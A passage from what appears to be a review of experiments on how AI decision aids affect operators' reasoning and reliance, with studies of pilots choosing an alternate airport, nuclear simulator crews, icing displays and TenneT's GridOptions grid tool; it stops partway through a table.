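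Evaluative AI still does part of the analysis. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke observe that the machine usually produces the evidence without the user's involvement. An operator could therefore get used to counting the points for and against without asking where they come from. Holmberg and colleagues place a "reflection machine", which responds to the user's own analysis with questions, lower on the scale of automation. At the tank, it might ask, "If the controller has failed, what should happen when you open the valve by hand?" This leaves the reasoning to the operator, but they offer only a conceptual argument for it and no measurements. During an alarm flood, a question without an answer could add to the operator's workload.

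In a less demanding variant, the system recommends a check instead of an action. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, describe a proposal to redesign a hospital's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system would suggest laboratory tests that could reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition, rather than give only a risk score.

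Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, explored a wider range of support for sepsis. They observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, and had 25 physicians think aloud while planning treatment for difficult cases. The physicians saw several kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of a case, what other doctors had done, or a recommended plan. Each kind affected their reasoning differently, for example by helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. Having physicians think aloud reveals such effects better than counting accepted recommendations, but it doesn't show that the treatment plans improved.

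### Choosing an airport with and without a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues ran the most realistic comparison of recommendations with hints. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and had them fly a simulated Airbus A320 in three scenarios, each of which forced them to choose another airport. A tablet showed the surrounding airports in a table, with their runways and weather, the flying time to each and the fuel that would remain. Each pilot used one of four versions:

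- **No AI:** the table appeared in an emergency, without any assessment.
- **Recommendations:** in an emergency, the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- **Hints:** the table was available throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway highlighted in yellow or red. The system adjusted the highlights to the emergency but never recommended an airport.
- **Hints, then recommendations:** the pilot had hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

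The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, but it combined so many criteria that a pilot could not easily tell why an airport ranked first.

In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But all other aircraft bound for Hamburg also had to land elsewhere, and Hanover was filling up. The system had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the data in the table. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

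| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI is statistically significant. If hints and recommendations were equally misleading, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six to four in this direction about 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a recommendation can stop professionals from thinking of something the system leaves out, but weak evidence that hints are safer.

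The hints also introduced a bias. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system highlighted this in red. Pilots without AI mentioned the wet runway briefly, if at all. Many pilots who saw the highlight found it hard to ignore, even though they thought the runway was fine. A highlight leaves the choice to the pilot, but it already reflects a judgement about what counts as a problem.

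The pilots' comments help explain how the recommendations affected them. Two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, from the situation to a decision. Pilots who reasoned backward started from the recommended airport and looked for anything wrong with it. They could search the whole table without finding the problem, because the table didn't show it. This failure differs from skipping checks, because an AutoCAMS participant who opened every necessary reading had the contradiction on the screen, while these pilots had to think of the traffic without a cue from the display.

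Recommendations did not clearly save time compared with hints. After an engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than pilots without it, though the result for recommendations alone was borderline. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, also a borderline result. Many of the pilots with both had used the hints in normal flight to pick an airport for an urgent landing, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots with only the recommendation had to check it before deciding. In the Hamburg scenario, which was not urgent, pilots took about equally long with each version.

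Planning ahead works only if the emergency resembles the one pilots planned for. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine failure, and meanwhile the aircraft flew on and their plans went out of date. For Hamburg, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed an airport convenient for the passengers.

All 32 pilots accepted the hints, but they disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot worried that pilots would take a long time because they would want to question the computer, decide for themselves and use all the information at once. Thirty said that the main benefit was having the information in one place, which the version without AI also provided.

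This was a control task only until the pilots chose an airport. They had to announce their choice but did not have to fly there, so the experiment does not show how well they would have coped with the consequences. The instruments also do not show that an airport is nearly full, whereas an operator who enters the wrong nitrogen flow can see that the pressure is still falling.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

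A designer who keeps the recommendation can add the reasons for it, hoping that users will notice when the reasons are bad. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this on a one-off judgement with 752 people recruited online. After studying ten past decisions, participants predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

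Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final one. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer. A third of them saw only the AI's recommendation. The others also saw either a short or a long version of its reasoning, which a Google language model had written.

| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
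| Final agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement by one or two points when people had no more information than the AI, and by about four when they had important information that the AI lacked. So the reasoning had more influence when people had better grounds to disagree. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

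Chen and colleagues conclude from the smaller gains in accuracy that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. That may overstate the harm, because they also report that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was the better policy. People who start with a higher score have less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

The experiment resembles a situation operators face. Suppose an operator knows that a maintenance crew has shut off the nitrogen line, but the AI lacks this information and gives a fluent explanation of why the controller must have failed. The operator must then decide how much weight to give their own information, much as the participants did. But operators know their plant better than the participants knew hiring, and they soon see whether an action has worked, whereas Chen and colleagues gave participants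 no feedback. The effect could therefore be quite different in size in a control room.

Explanations can also affect what people learn. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people made decisions with an AI that explained its advice. When the advice was correct but the explanation was wrong, people learned faulty reasoning that hampered them when they later worked without the AI. At the tank, a box might recommend the right flow but name the wrong fault. The pressure would recover, which would seem to confirm the explanation, and the operator would remember a false cause. Response times and error counts would not reveal the damage to the operator's mental model, because the immediate result would look like a success.

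Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They found it more promising to get people to put effort into verifying the advice, but they also cite earlier work in which people trusted automation more when it was harder to verify. Designers who want operators to check should therefore make the evidence easy to reach. An explanation helps if it names the reading that would prove it wrong. Trials of transparent displays with reactor crews are more relevant to control rooms than most of the studies in the review.

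### Telling operators where the AI is weak

A specific warning seems to help more than an explanation, and some of the evidence for this comes from a control task. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people controlled a changing process with AI support. They told one group about a specific situation in which the AI could make errors, and left another group uninformed. The informed group performed better, particularly when the AI was wrong. After working with the AI, the two groups trusted it about equally.

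A specific warning can be efficient because it identifies which advice to check. In the earlier example, rare faults caused 2% of alarms but accounted for most of the wrong advice. An operator who checks the advice only for those alarms gets about 80% of the benefit of checking everything, with 2% of the effort.

To do this, operators have to recognise situations in which the AI is weak. "The AI is less reliable for rare faults" is little use to an operator who doesn't yet know which fault has occurred. "The AI has no data on which equipment is under repair" is better, because the operator can check the maintenance list. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pilots were warned that the system used only the information in the table. The warning was accurate but did not mention traffic, and six of the eight pilots who were given recommendations overlooked traffic. Seventeen of the 32 pilots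 wanted to know what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport.

Studies of one-off judgements show similar but less consistent results. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes with an AI's help. They did better when given information about the AI's performance, and they trusted the AI more appropriately when it conveyed its strengths and weaknesses. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments on a classification task. In the first, people made fewer errors after learning how often the AI was wrong. In the second, they made fewer errors after a general warning. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong advice, but they were less likely to repeat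 the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone.

Simply telling people to be careful works less well. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told people to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. This helped in one of four experiments, and overall performance tended to be slightly worse. Skitka's instruction to verify had no clear effect. Such instructions call for more effort on every case but don't indicate which cases need it most.

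The AI can also show its confidence in each recommendation, to warn operators when that recommendation may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that this has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on a model, provided that the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. But a model can show high confidence in a wrong diagnosis, which discourages operators from making the check that would expose the error. Developers also can't warn operators about weaknesses they haven't found.

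### Asking for the operator's judgement first

One pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study described how a crew can use this method. A captain who announces a preferred airport and asks for objections will probably hear none, so the captain should keep quiet until the first officer has proposed an airport. The crew then has two opinions instead of one. A decision aid could likewise hide its recommendation until the operator has entered a diagnosis.

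Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies found such methods reduced over-reliance, but that users disliked them. People also get no help while they are deciding, which is when they may need it most. Holmberg and colleagues add that users still have to reconcile two separate analyses, and may keep their first answer simply because it was their own.

More recent experiments, all on one-off judgements, are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues' participants always made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, yet seeing its reasoning still made them agree with it more. Judging first did not prevent this, but the experiment can't show whether participants would have agreed even more otherwise, because all of them judged first.

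*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested several ways of delaying the advice, such as waiting until people asked for it or showing it only when they disagreed with the AI. None significantly improved overall performance compared with showing the advice at once. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who did not ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct answers.

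Judging first also did little to help physicians notice that an AI was getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 24 physicians saw the AI's recommendation straight away and 24 made their own assessment first, while the AI's reliability declined. Afterwards, only three in each group reported noticing the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, ten of those who saw the recommendation straight away and eight of those who judged first said they had noticed it. The physicians who judged first had a record of their own opinions to compare with the AI's, but they became less confident in those opinions even though their unaided performance did not fall. An operator who loses confidence like this might assume that a disagreement with the AI is their own mistake.

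The delay matters more in a control room. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with the AI reacted about 200 seconds sooner when the nitrogen supply failed. If naming a suspected cause took 20 seconds, most of that advantage would remain. But naming a cause for each of ten alarms would take 200 seconds, and the reactor could overheat in that time. A designer could ask for a diagnosis only when time allows, or encourage operators to form a plan before anything goes wrong, as the pilots did with the hints.

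### Practising against a machine that makes mistakes

When a machine acts by itself, the operator's job is to notice if it goes wrong. *Shadow operator* describes a training program for an air-separation plant, where operators have to adjust ten controls together whenever the demand for oxygen changes. The program can demonstrate the task, share the controls, give advice or take over when a trainee is stuck. In its "troublemaker" mode, it runs the simulated plant but may deliberately run it badly.

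The troublemaker picks at random from nine faulty ways of operating and one correct way. It can aim for the wrong targets, move the controls out of step with one another, or act on a false measurement. This last fault reproduces the cause of the nitrogen blockage at the real plant, where an engineer's calibration had left an important reading about 2.6% too low. The trainee can leave the algorithm in charge or take control, but always taking control is also a mistake because the algorithm is sometimes right.

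The researchers tested the program with two novices, one who learned from it and one who learned from the plant's chief operator. Over the last six of 27 examinations, the novice who learned from the program averaged 91.7 out of 100, and the other averaged 85.3. In three further tasks, the algorithm made wrong decisions, and the novice who had trained with the program took control sooner each time.

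With one person per method, nobody can tell whether the program or the person made the difference. The result is also weak evidence about practice with faults, because the researchers left the troublemaker switched off during the training and used it for the final test. If the program did help, the novice may have learned to recognise unusual behaviour by watching the algorithm work correctly many times. The AutoCAMS experiments are better evidence for staging mistakes, because trainees who had met a particular kind of failure guarded against that kind later.

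Even the faster novice took at least 114 seconds to take over after a wrong decision, because the plant's readings respond slowly to a bad action. An operator who waits for the readings to change will be at least that late. To act sooner, the operator would have to watch the algorithm's actions and know the plant well enough to predict their effects.

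## Simulator studies with professional operators

Professional operators know far more about their plant than the students in most of the experiments above. They work in crews and have dealt with real faults, so they may notice bad advice that a student would follow. But experience also lets people act without working through every step, so a professional may accept a plausible recommendation faster than a student.

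Researchers can test professional operators in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a real control room driven by a realistic model of the plant. Crews have little time for research, so these experiments are usually small.

### Airline controllers in an unfamiliar disruption

Professionals skip steps even without an AI tool, so judging what a tool changes requires knowing how they work without it. Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015), in *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, studied this at a European airline, whose controllers maintain the flight schedule by delaying or cancelling flights and rebooking passengers. Ten controllers and five of the duty managers who supervise them took part. Nine of the 15 had more than 10,000 hours of experience in their current job.

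Each participant had to plan for a winter storm that would sharply reduce the number of flights the airport could handle. A former duty manager had helped invent the storm, and the airline had recorded nothing comparable in ten years. Participants could look up live data on crews and aircraft in their usual programs, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then matched their statements to the steps of Rasmussen's decision ladder. They classified moves along the full sequence of steps as knowledge-based and all others as rule-based.

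By that definition, 69% of the moves were rule-based. About half of the statements were about making sense of the situation, and only 17% were about weighing goals and options, although the event was new to everyone. The table lists the most common moves that skipped a step, and two moves that went back to test a planned action.

| Move | People who made it | Average times |
|---|---|---|
| From the facts to what will happen, without settling the present state | 14 of 15 | 5 |
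| From the facts straight to an action | 15 of 15 | 4 |
| From what will happen straight to an action | 12 of 15 | 4 |
| From an action back to the facts, to see whether it fits | 15 of 15 | 4 |
| From an action back to what will happen, to see whether it fits | 12 of 15 | 3 |

All 15 controllers skipped steps and would have seemed careless if judged on that alone, but they also checked. A controller might think of cancelling flights as soon as they heard the forecast, then look for limits such as crew hours or maintenance, and use those to decide which flights to cancel and when.

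Two experienced controllers ranked the finished plans from best to worst. People who followed the full sequence more often tended to have worse plans, with a rank correlation of −0.52. The correlation was about the same for making sense of the situation and for planning actions, but close to zero for weighing options. With only 15 people, the true correlation for the full sequence could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8.

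Richters and colleagues had expected careful reasoning to help in an unfamiliar event. They suggest that the better controllers broke the storm into problems they already knew. For example, most participants separated delayed departures from delayed arrivals, then divided the departures into flights that would reach an airport after it had closed for the night and flights whose crews would run out of working hours. Each part had a familiar remedy, which they adjusted to fit.

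That is plausible, but the correlation could also run the other way. A controller who doesn't recognise a good solution has to reason step by step and may well end up with a worse plan, so difficulty with the problem could explain both. The setting may also have favoured quick answers, since nobody carried out the plans and the judges worked from short summaries of each person's goals and actions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that making experts go through every step would improve their decisions, and Richters and colleagues advise the airline against forcing them to.

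An operator can go through the complete sequence of steps without much reasoning. One participant entered the airport's reduced capacity into an estimation program and got an estimated delay of two and a half hours. The researchers give this as an example of knowledge-based sensemaking, although the program made the forecast.

Another participant, a controller, described a tool that lists flights to cancel. The tool isn't connected to the crew schedules, so the controller would ask the crew schedulers whether its proposal was feasible. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the system had no data on air traffic, and most of the pilots who received recommendations failed to make this kind of check. The controller knew what the tool left out, presumably from using it at work, whereas the pilots were new to theirs.

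### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

The controllers' tools left most of the decision to them. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to study what happens as machines take over more of the work. They found that more automation improves performance while it works but leaves people worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

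The 18 experiments measured different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision. The meta-analysis therefore used only the order of the results. For each experiment, it calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

Here *A* is the number of pairs of conditions that differed in automation, and *B* is the number that differed significantly in their results. *C* is the number in which the higher degree of automation had a significantly better result, and *D* is the number in which it had a significantly worse one.

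Manzey and colleagues' first AutoCAMS experiment shows how this works. Three groups used aids with different degrees of automation, giving three pairs to compare. After losing the aid, the group with the most automated one controlled the cabin worse than the other two, which did about equally well. So *C* is 0, *D* is 2, *A* is 3 and *B* is 2, and τ is −2/√6, or −0.82. This correlation is strong, but it reflects only the order of the groups. The group that did worst had become only slightly worse at keeping the oxygen within range.

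These are the averages across experiments. The last column is the probability of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation made no difference.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance after losing the aid | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
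| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

The benefit in routine work is well established. The losses of performance and awareness are less certain, because the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected. A test for effects in either direction would double the p-values, and neither loss would then be significant at the usual 5% level.

The researchers also looked separately at six experiments that compared aids that analyse information for people with aids that choose an action for them. The average for performance after losing the aid was −0.90. They concluded that people have most trouble when a machine starts to choose the action. This is the best-known result of the meta-analysis, and it is relevant to whether the suggestion box at the methanol tank should recommend a nitrogen flow or only name the fault. But only two of the six experiments measured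 what happened after people lost the aid, and both used AutoCAMS and tested engineering students in Berlin.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the evidence provides little information about complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. Two of these used military personnel on tasks outside or only partly within their expertise, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

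These four experiments contributed 12 correlations to the meta-analysis, and ten were zero. Of the other two, one showed that more automation improved routine performance, and the other showed that it made routine performance worse. These results leave a serious gap in the case for applying the lumberjack effect to professionals. However, a zero means only that an experiment found no significant difference, and a small experiment can miss a real effect.

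### Reactor crews with an automated procedure

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology then tested the lumberjack effect with professionals. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Their earlier paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) had presented statistics from what appears to be the same experiment, which researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway ran in 2002.

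Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, which stops the pressure from rising too high. They followed the test procedure by hand or with a computerised procedure system that offered three degrees of automated support. At some point a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it. The researchers measured how quickly the crews responded and had the crews' performance, workload and situation awareness assessed.

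Neither performance nor workload differed significantly between the versions. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore warn designers against applying predictions from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

The operators' own opinions were less favourable to automation. With more automation, they rated their cooperation with the system lower and reported more difficulty keeping up with what the procedure was doing. The 2018 slides mark the reported difficulty in keeping up as support for the lumberjack effect.

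The slides give effect sizes of 0.30 for situation awareness, 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for the difficulty of keeping up, which makes the gain in awareness look larger than one of the two drawbacks. But these figures are not comparable. The effect size here is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the degree of automation accounts for once other factors are set aside:

η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

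Each effect size is calculated from the test statistic, *F*, and its two degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of versions and the number of people. For cooperation, *F* is 14.69 with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, which gives an effect size of 0.41. For the difficulty of keeping up, *F* is 5.12, which gives 0.20. For situation awareness, *F* is 2.68, which gives 0.11. The gain in awareness is the smallest of the three effects and is borderline significant. The larger figure of 0.30 for awareness comes from a different test, for a steady rise across the four versions.

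The degrees of freedom also suggest that the researchers analysed about two dozen operators individually rather than by crew. Members of a crew talk to each other and see the same events, so their scores are not independent, and the results for both the operators' awareness and their complaints are less certain than the statistics imply.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues published a reply in 2020 with five objections. The most important is that the lumberjack effect is about aids that stop working or make mistakes, whereas in this experiment the valve failed and the procedure system kept working correctly. A more automated system might well help a crew handle a broken valve, and this would not contradict the meta-analysis.

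Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier work supports this objection. In their 2018 article, they classified the crews' performance as routine and left empty the column for performance after the aid was lost. In 2020, they classified the same performance as performance during a failure and wrote that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Neither category fits well when a valve in the plant breaks but the aid still works.

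Another objection is the lack of a measure of routine performance. A trade-off can only be shown by establishing both that automation helped the crews in normal operation and that it made them perform worse later.

Wickens and colleagues also doubt that the experiment measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators filled in a questionnaire about which process variables had been important. At the methanol tank, an operator could know from training that the nitrogen flow was important, and get credit for saying so, without ever seeing it fall to zero. Knowing what to watch is part of understanding a plant, but a crew could get better at this while losing track of the readings.

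Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism in their slides. They replied that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. They added that other experiments at the laboratory had used much the same methods and found the effects they were designed to detect. These results show that the questionnaire measures something real, but not that it would detect an operator who had lost track of a valve.

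The fourth objection is that eight crews may be too few. Suppose each crew uses two versions of the procedure system, and the true difference between the versions is half the standard deviation of the crews' differences. A standard test on eight crews would detect this difference only about one time in four. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference would have to be more than twice that size. So the results make a very large loss of performance unlikely, but they could easily have missed a smaller loss that would still matter in a plant.

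However, low power cannot explain why awareness rose. If more automation had badly damaged the operators' understanding of which variables mattered, a steady rise across four versions would be surprising. This is Jamieson and Skraaning's most useful evidence, and it suggests that crews can follow an automated procedure and still understand its purpose.

Wickens and colleagues argue that the operators' complaints deserve more weight. Experienced operators may sense that they would struggle with a harder fault, even if they coped with this one. Or they may simply dislike a system that takes over work they are good at. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the crews never faced a fault for which the procedure system was wrong or missing.

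The crews' results count against the idea that any increase in automation dulls professionals so much that they miss a fault in the plant, but they have little bearing on whether professionals would catch a mistake by the aid. Crews also met more than one failure in the session, and after the first they probably expected others. In the AutoCAMS experiments, even one earlier failure made students check more carefully for a long time.

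### Other experiments with nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning cite three more nuclear experiments in their 2018 slides and argue that together the experiments show a consistent pattern. Each experiment is weak evidence by itself.

In one study, run in 2002 on a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. More automation had no significant effect on how they handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. But the participants were mostly engineers without an operator's licence, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures. The reported statistics also imply that there were only six of them. A study that small can detect a large benefit, as this one did for routine work, but it cannot rule out that automation made the other outcomes worse.

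An experiment at Halden in 2009 used much more automation. The system took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power and monitored the plant for simple deviations, while the operators stepped in when something failed. To find moments when operators had lost touch with the process, the researchers looked for drops in awareness and performance, and had a process expert press a button whenever a crew seemed out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which the operators had kept up. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had expected did not occur.

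This is encouraging, because the automation was doing nearly all the work. But the operators had never used such a system before, so they had not seen it succeed for long enough to make them complacent. The search also started from unusually poor results, so it might have missed an operator who was not following events but had no need to act.

The 2009 experiment varied several other things at the same time, including how many reactors a crew looked after and how *transparent* the automation was, meaning how clearly the display showed what the automation was doing. This makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one change. Jamieson and Skraaning have since urged their colleagues to be less enthusiastic about transparency, and complain that researchers often use the word vaguely.

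The oldest of the experiments, from 1998, had a more basic problem with how its scenarios were classified. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm this sorting from the simulator's records. They looked at how many automatic controllers, protections and other devices had been active in each scenario, for how long, and how often operators had done the work by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on how they combined these figures.

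Airlines have run into the same difficulty. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, found that several airlines had told their pilots to choose between fixed levels of automation, but dropped the scheme after some experience with it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, and the combinations do not form a single scale from less to more automation.

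The idea still works well enough for a single aid, such as the suggestion box, but less well for a whole control room, where one system may recommend an action, another may carry one out and a third may only sound an alarm. A manager will learn more by asking which steps of the decision ladder operators still carry out for each kind of fault than by asking whether the plant has too much automation.

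### Pilots with wrong advice

Much of the disagreement about how decision aids affect professional operators comes from treating three different problems as one: the aid stops working, it gives wrong advice, or it works correctly while something else in the plant fails.

| What goes wrong | At the tank | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The aid stops | The suggestion box goes blank. | Diagnose the fault and choose an action without help |
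| The aid is wrong | The box recommends more nitrogen, but the supply has failed. | Notice that the advice doesn't fit the readings, and reject it |
| Only the plant fails | A valve sticks, and the box correctly reports it. | Understand the advice and carry it out |

The reactor crews faced the third problem. The meta-analysis dealt mainly with the first, and its only such data on professionals came from the air traffic controllers, who showed no significant effect. An AI tool that calculates its diagnosis from live sensors is likely to cause the second problem more often than a fixed procedure does, because it may keep giving fluent answers when a sensor is faulty.

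Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied that problem with pilots. Their aid was based on a "smart icing system", which was then under development. Such a system measures changes in the aircraft's performance and control to work out how ice is affecting it (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002).

Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they met icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that described the icing condition, and nine had a *command display* that told them what to do about it. On the decision ladder, the status display identifies the state of the aircraft and leaves the choice of action to the pilot, while the command display also chooses the action. The two displays therefore lie on either side of the boundary that the meta-analysis identified as critical.

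Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition.

These results closely match the lumberjack effect, and they come from professionals doing their own job under time pressure. Yet Jamieson and Skraaning's table of experiments on complex work lists this experiment only as a case in which more automation improved performance. The table uses the categories of the meta-analysis, which had a column for losing the aid but none for performance with wrong advice. The table therefore omits the best evidence that professionals perform worse when given wrong advice.

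The result for unfamiliar icing also fits the theory. A pilot who knows how a certain kind of icing feels can compare the advice with the aircraft's behaviour, but a pilot who has never met it has little to compare the advice with. The experienced pilot therefore has a higher *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error, in the inequality for the value of a check. This means expertise protects professionals mainly in situations they know, where they also least need an aid.

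With nine pilots in each group, one or two unusual pilots could noticeably change the comparison between the displays. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on choosing an airport, which involved a different task and a different kind of mistake, advice also led professionals to make errors that most would have avoided without it.

Pilots who followed wrong advice may have skipped their checks, or they may have looked for signs of ice and found nothing clear enough to overrule the display in the time they had. We can't tell which from how they handled the aircraft. Pilots who did look might benefit from practice with kinds of icing they have not met before.

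Experienced pilots still made errors when given wrong advice, but they were using aids that were new to them. The airline controller who knew that the cancellation tool lacked crew schedules had knowledge of the tool that operators can't gain in a simulator session of a few hours. Operators who use the same aid every day can learn where it tends to go wrong, though they can also come to expect it to be right.

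## AI tools observed in working control rooms

Operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, have one of the first AI decision-support tools in a working control room. The tool, GridOptions, proposes switching plans for the next day when power lines are likely to be overloaded. Nobody deliberately introduces errors into a tool in daily use, so it is easier to find out what its users look at than whether they would catch a mistake.

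### What GridOptions computes

A grid is congested when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than is safe. TenneT began with a part of its 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and many solar parks want a connection. Operators can relieve congestion by paying power producers to change their output, which is expensive, or by reconfiguring substations so that power takes other routes. The lines entering a substation connect to metal bars called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation electrically, which changes how power flows through the network.

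Switching costs almost nothing, but there are too many combinations for a person to work through. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the tool searches them for nine substations. A fast approximation calculates the load on every line for each permitted configuration and each time step of the day, both with all equipment working and after the loss of any one component. A filter then keeps the configurations that stay within the limits for many hours in a row. From these the tool builds *strategies*, schedules that specify the configuration at every time step, and looks for those with the lowest total cost:

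cost = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ × cᵢ(t)

Here *t* indexes the time steps, each *cᵢ* is a quantity operators want to keep low, such as the heaviest load or the number of switching actions, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1.

Which plan ranks first depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers and a single time step, that plan A needs one switching action and leaves the busiest line at 97% of its limit, while plan B needs four and brings the line down to 82%. A lower score is better. With a weight of 0.1 on the load and 0.9 on the switching, A scores 10.6 and B scores 11.8, so A ranks first. With equal weights of 0.5, A scores 49 and B scores 43, so B ranks first.

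How much extra switching a lower load is worth is a matter of judgment, so the tool draws many sets of weights at random, finds the best strategies for each set, groups similar ones, and keeps 20 to 30 that differ in their merits and in the substations they use. The simulation program that operators already rely on then calculates the loads more precisely. The operator makes the final choice and can consider information that the tool did not have. This is a form of evaluative AI, although the operator compares plans rather than diagnoses.

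The strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. In the first deployment, however, TenneT did not give operators a new set every day, because the full computation took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. Instead, engineers prepared a shortlist, which TenneT planned to revise about once a month after evaluating new strategies with the operators. Each day the tool recalculated how the listed strategies would perform with the new forecast. Operators could therefore do some of the checking before the shift, when there was more time.

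### Eight operators and twenty steps

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight users of GridOptions, who were senior operators. In individual sessions in the control room, each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task. Four operators completed every task unaided, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

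The researchers then recorded three of the eight doing larger tasks in their own way. They chose two who had done excellently and one who had done less well, to see whether unfamiliarity with the tool made a difference.

They analysed the recordings with the Joint Control Framework, a method that Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021. It places everything that a person or machine perceives, decides or does on a timeline and assigns it to a level of abstraction. On a power grid, the levels are:

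- **Physical:** the location and state of equipment, such as an open breaker.
- **Implementation:** a specific plan and the limits it has to respect.
- **Generic:** a reusable plan, such as a way of relieving a certain region.
- **Values:** how safe or efficient the result is, and the trade-offs between the two.
- **Goals:** what operators want to achieve, such as having a backup plan.
- **Frames:** what kind of situation this is, such as congestion or maintenance.

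Unlike Rasmussen's decision ladder, the framework records when each step took place and how close to the equipment the operator was looking.

The operators' work with GridOptions came to 20 steps.

| Steps | What the operator does |
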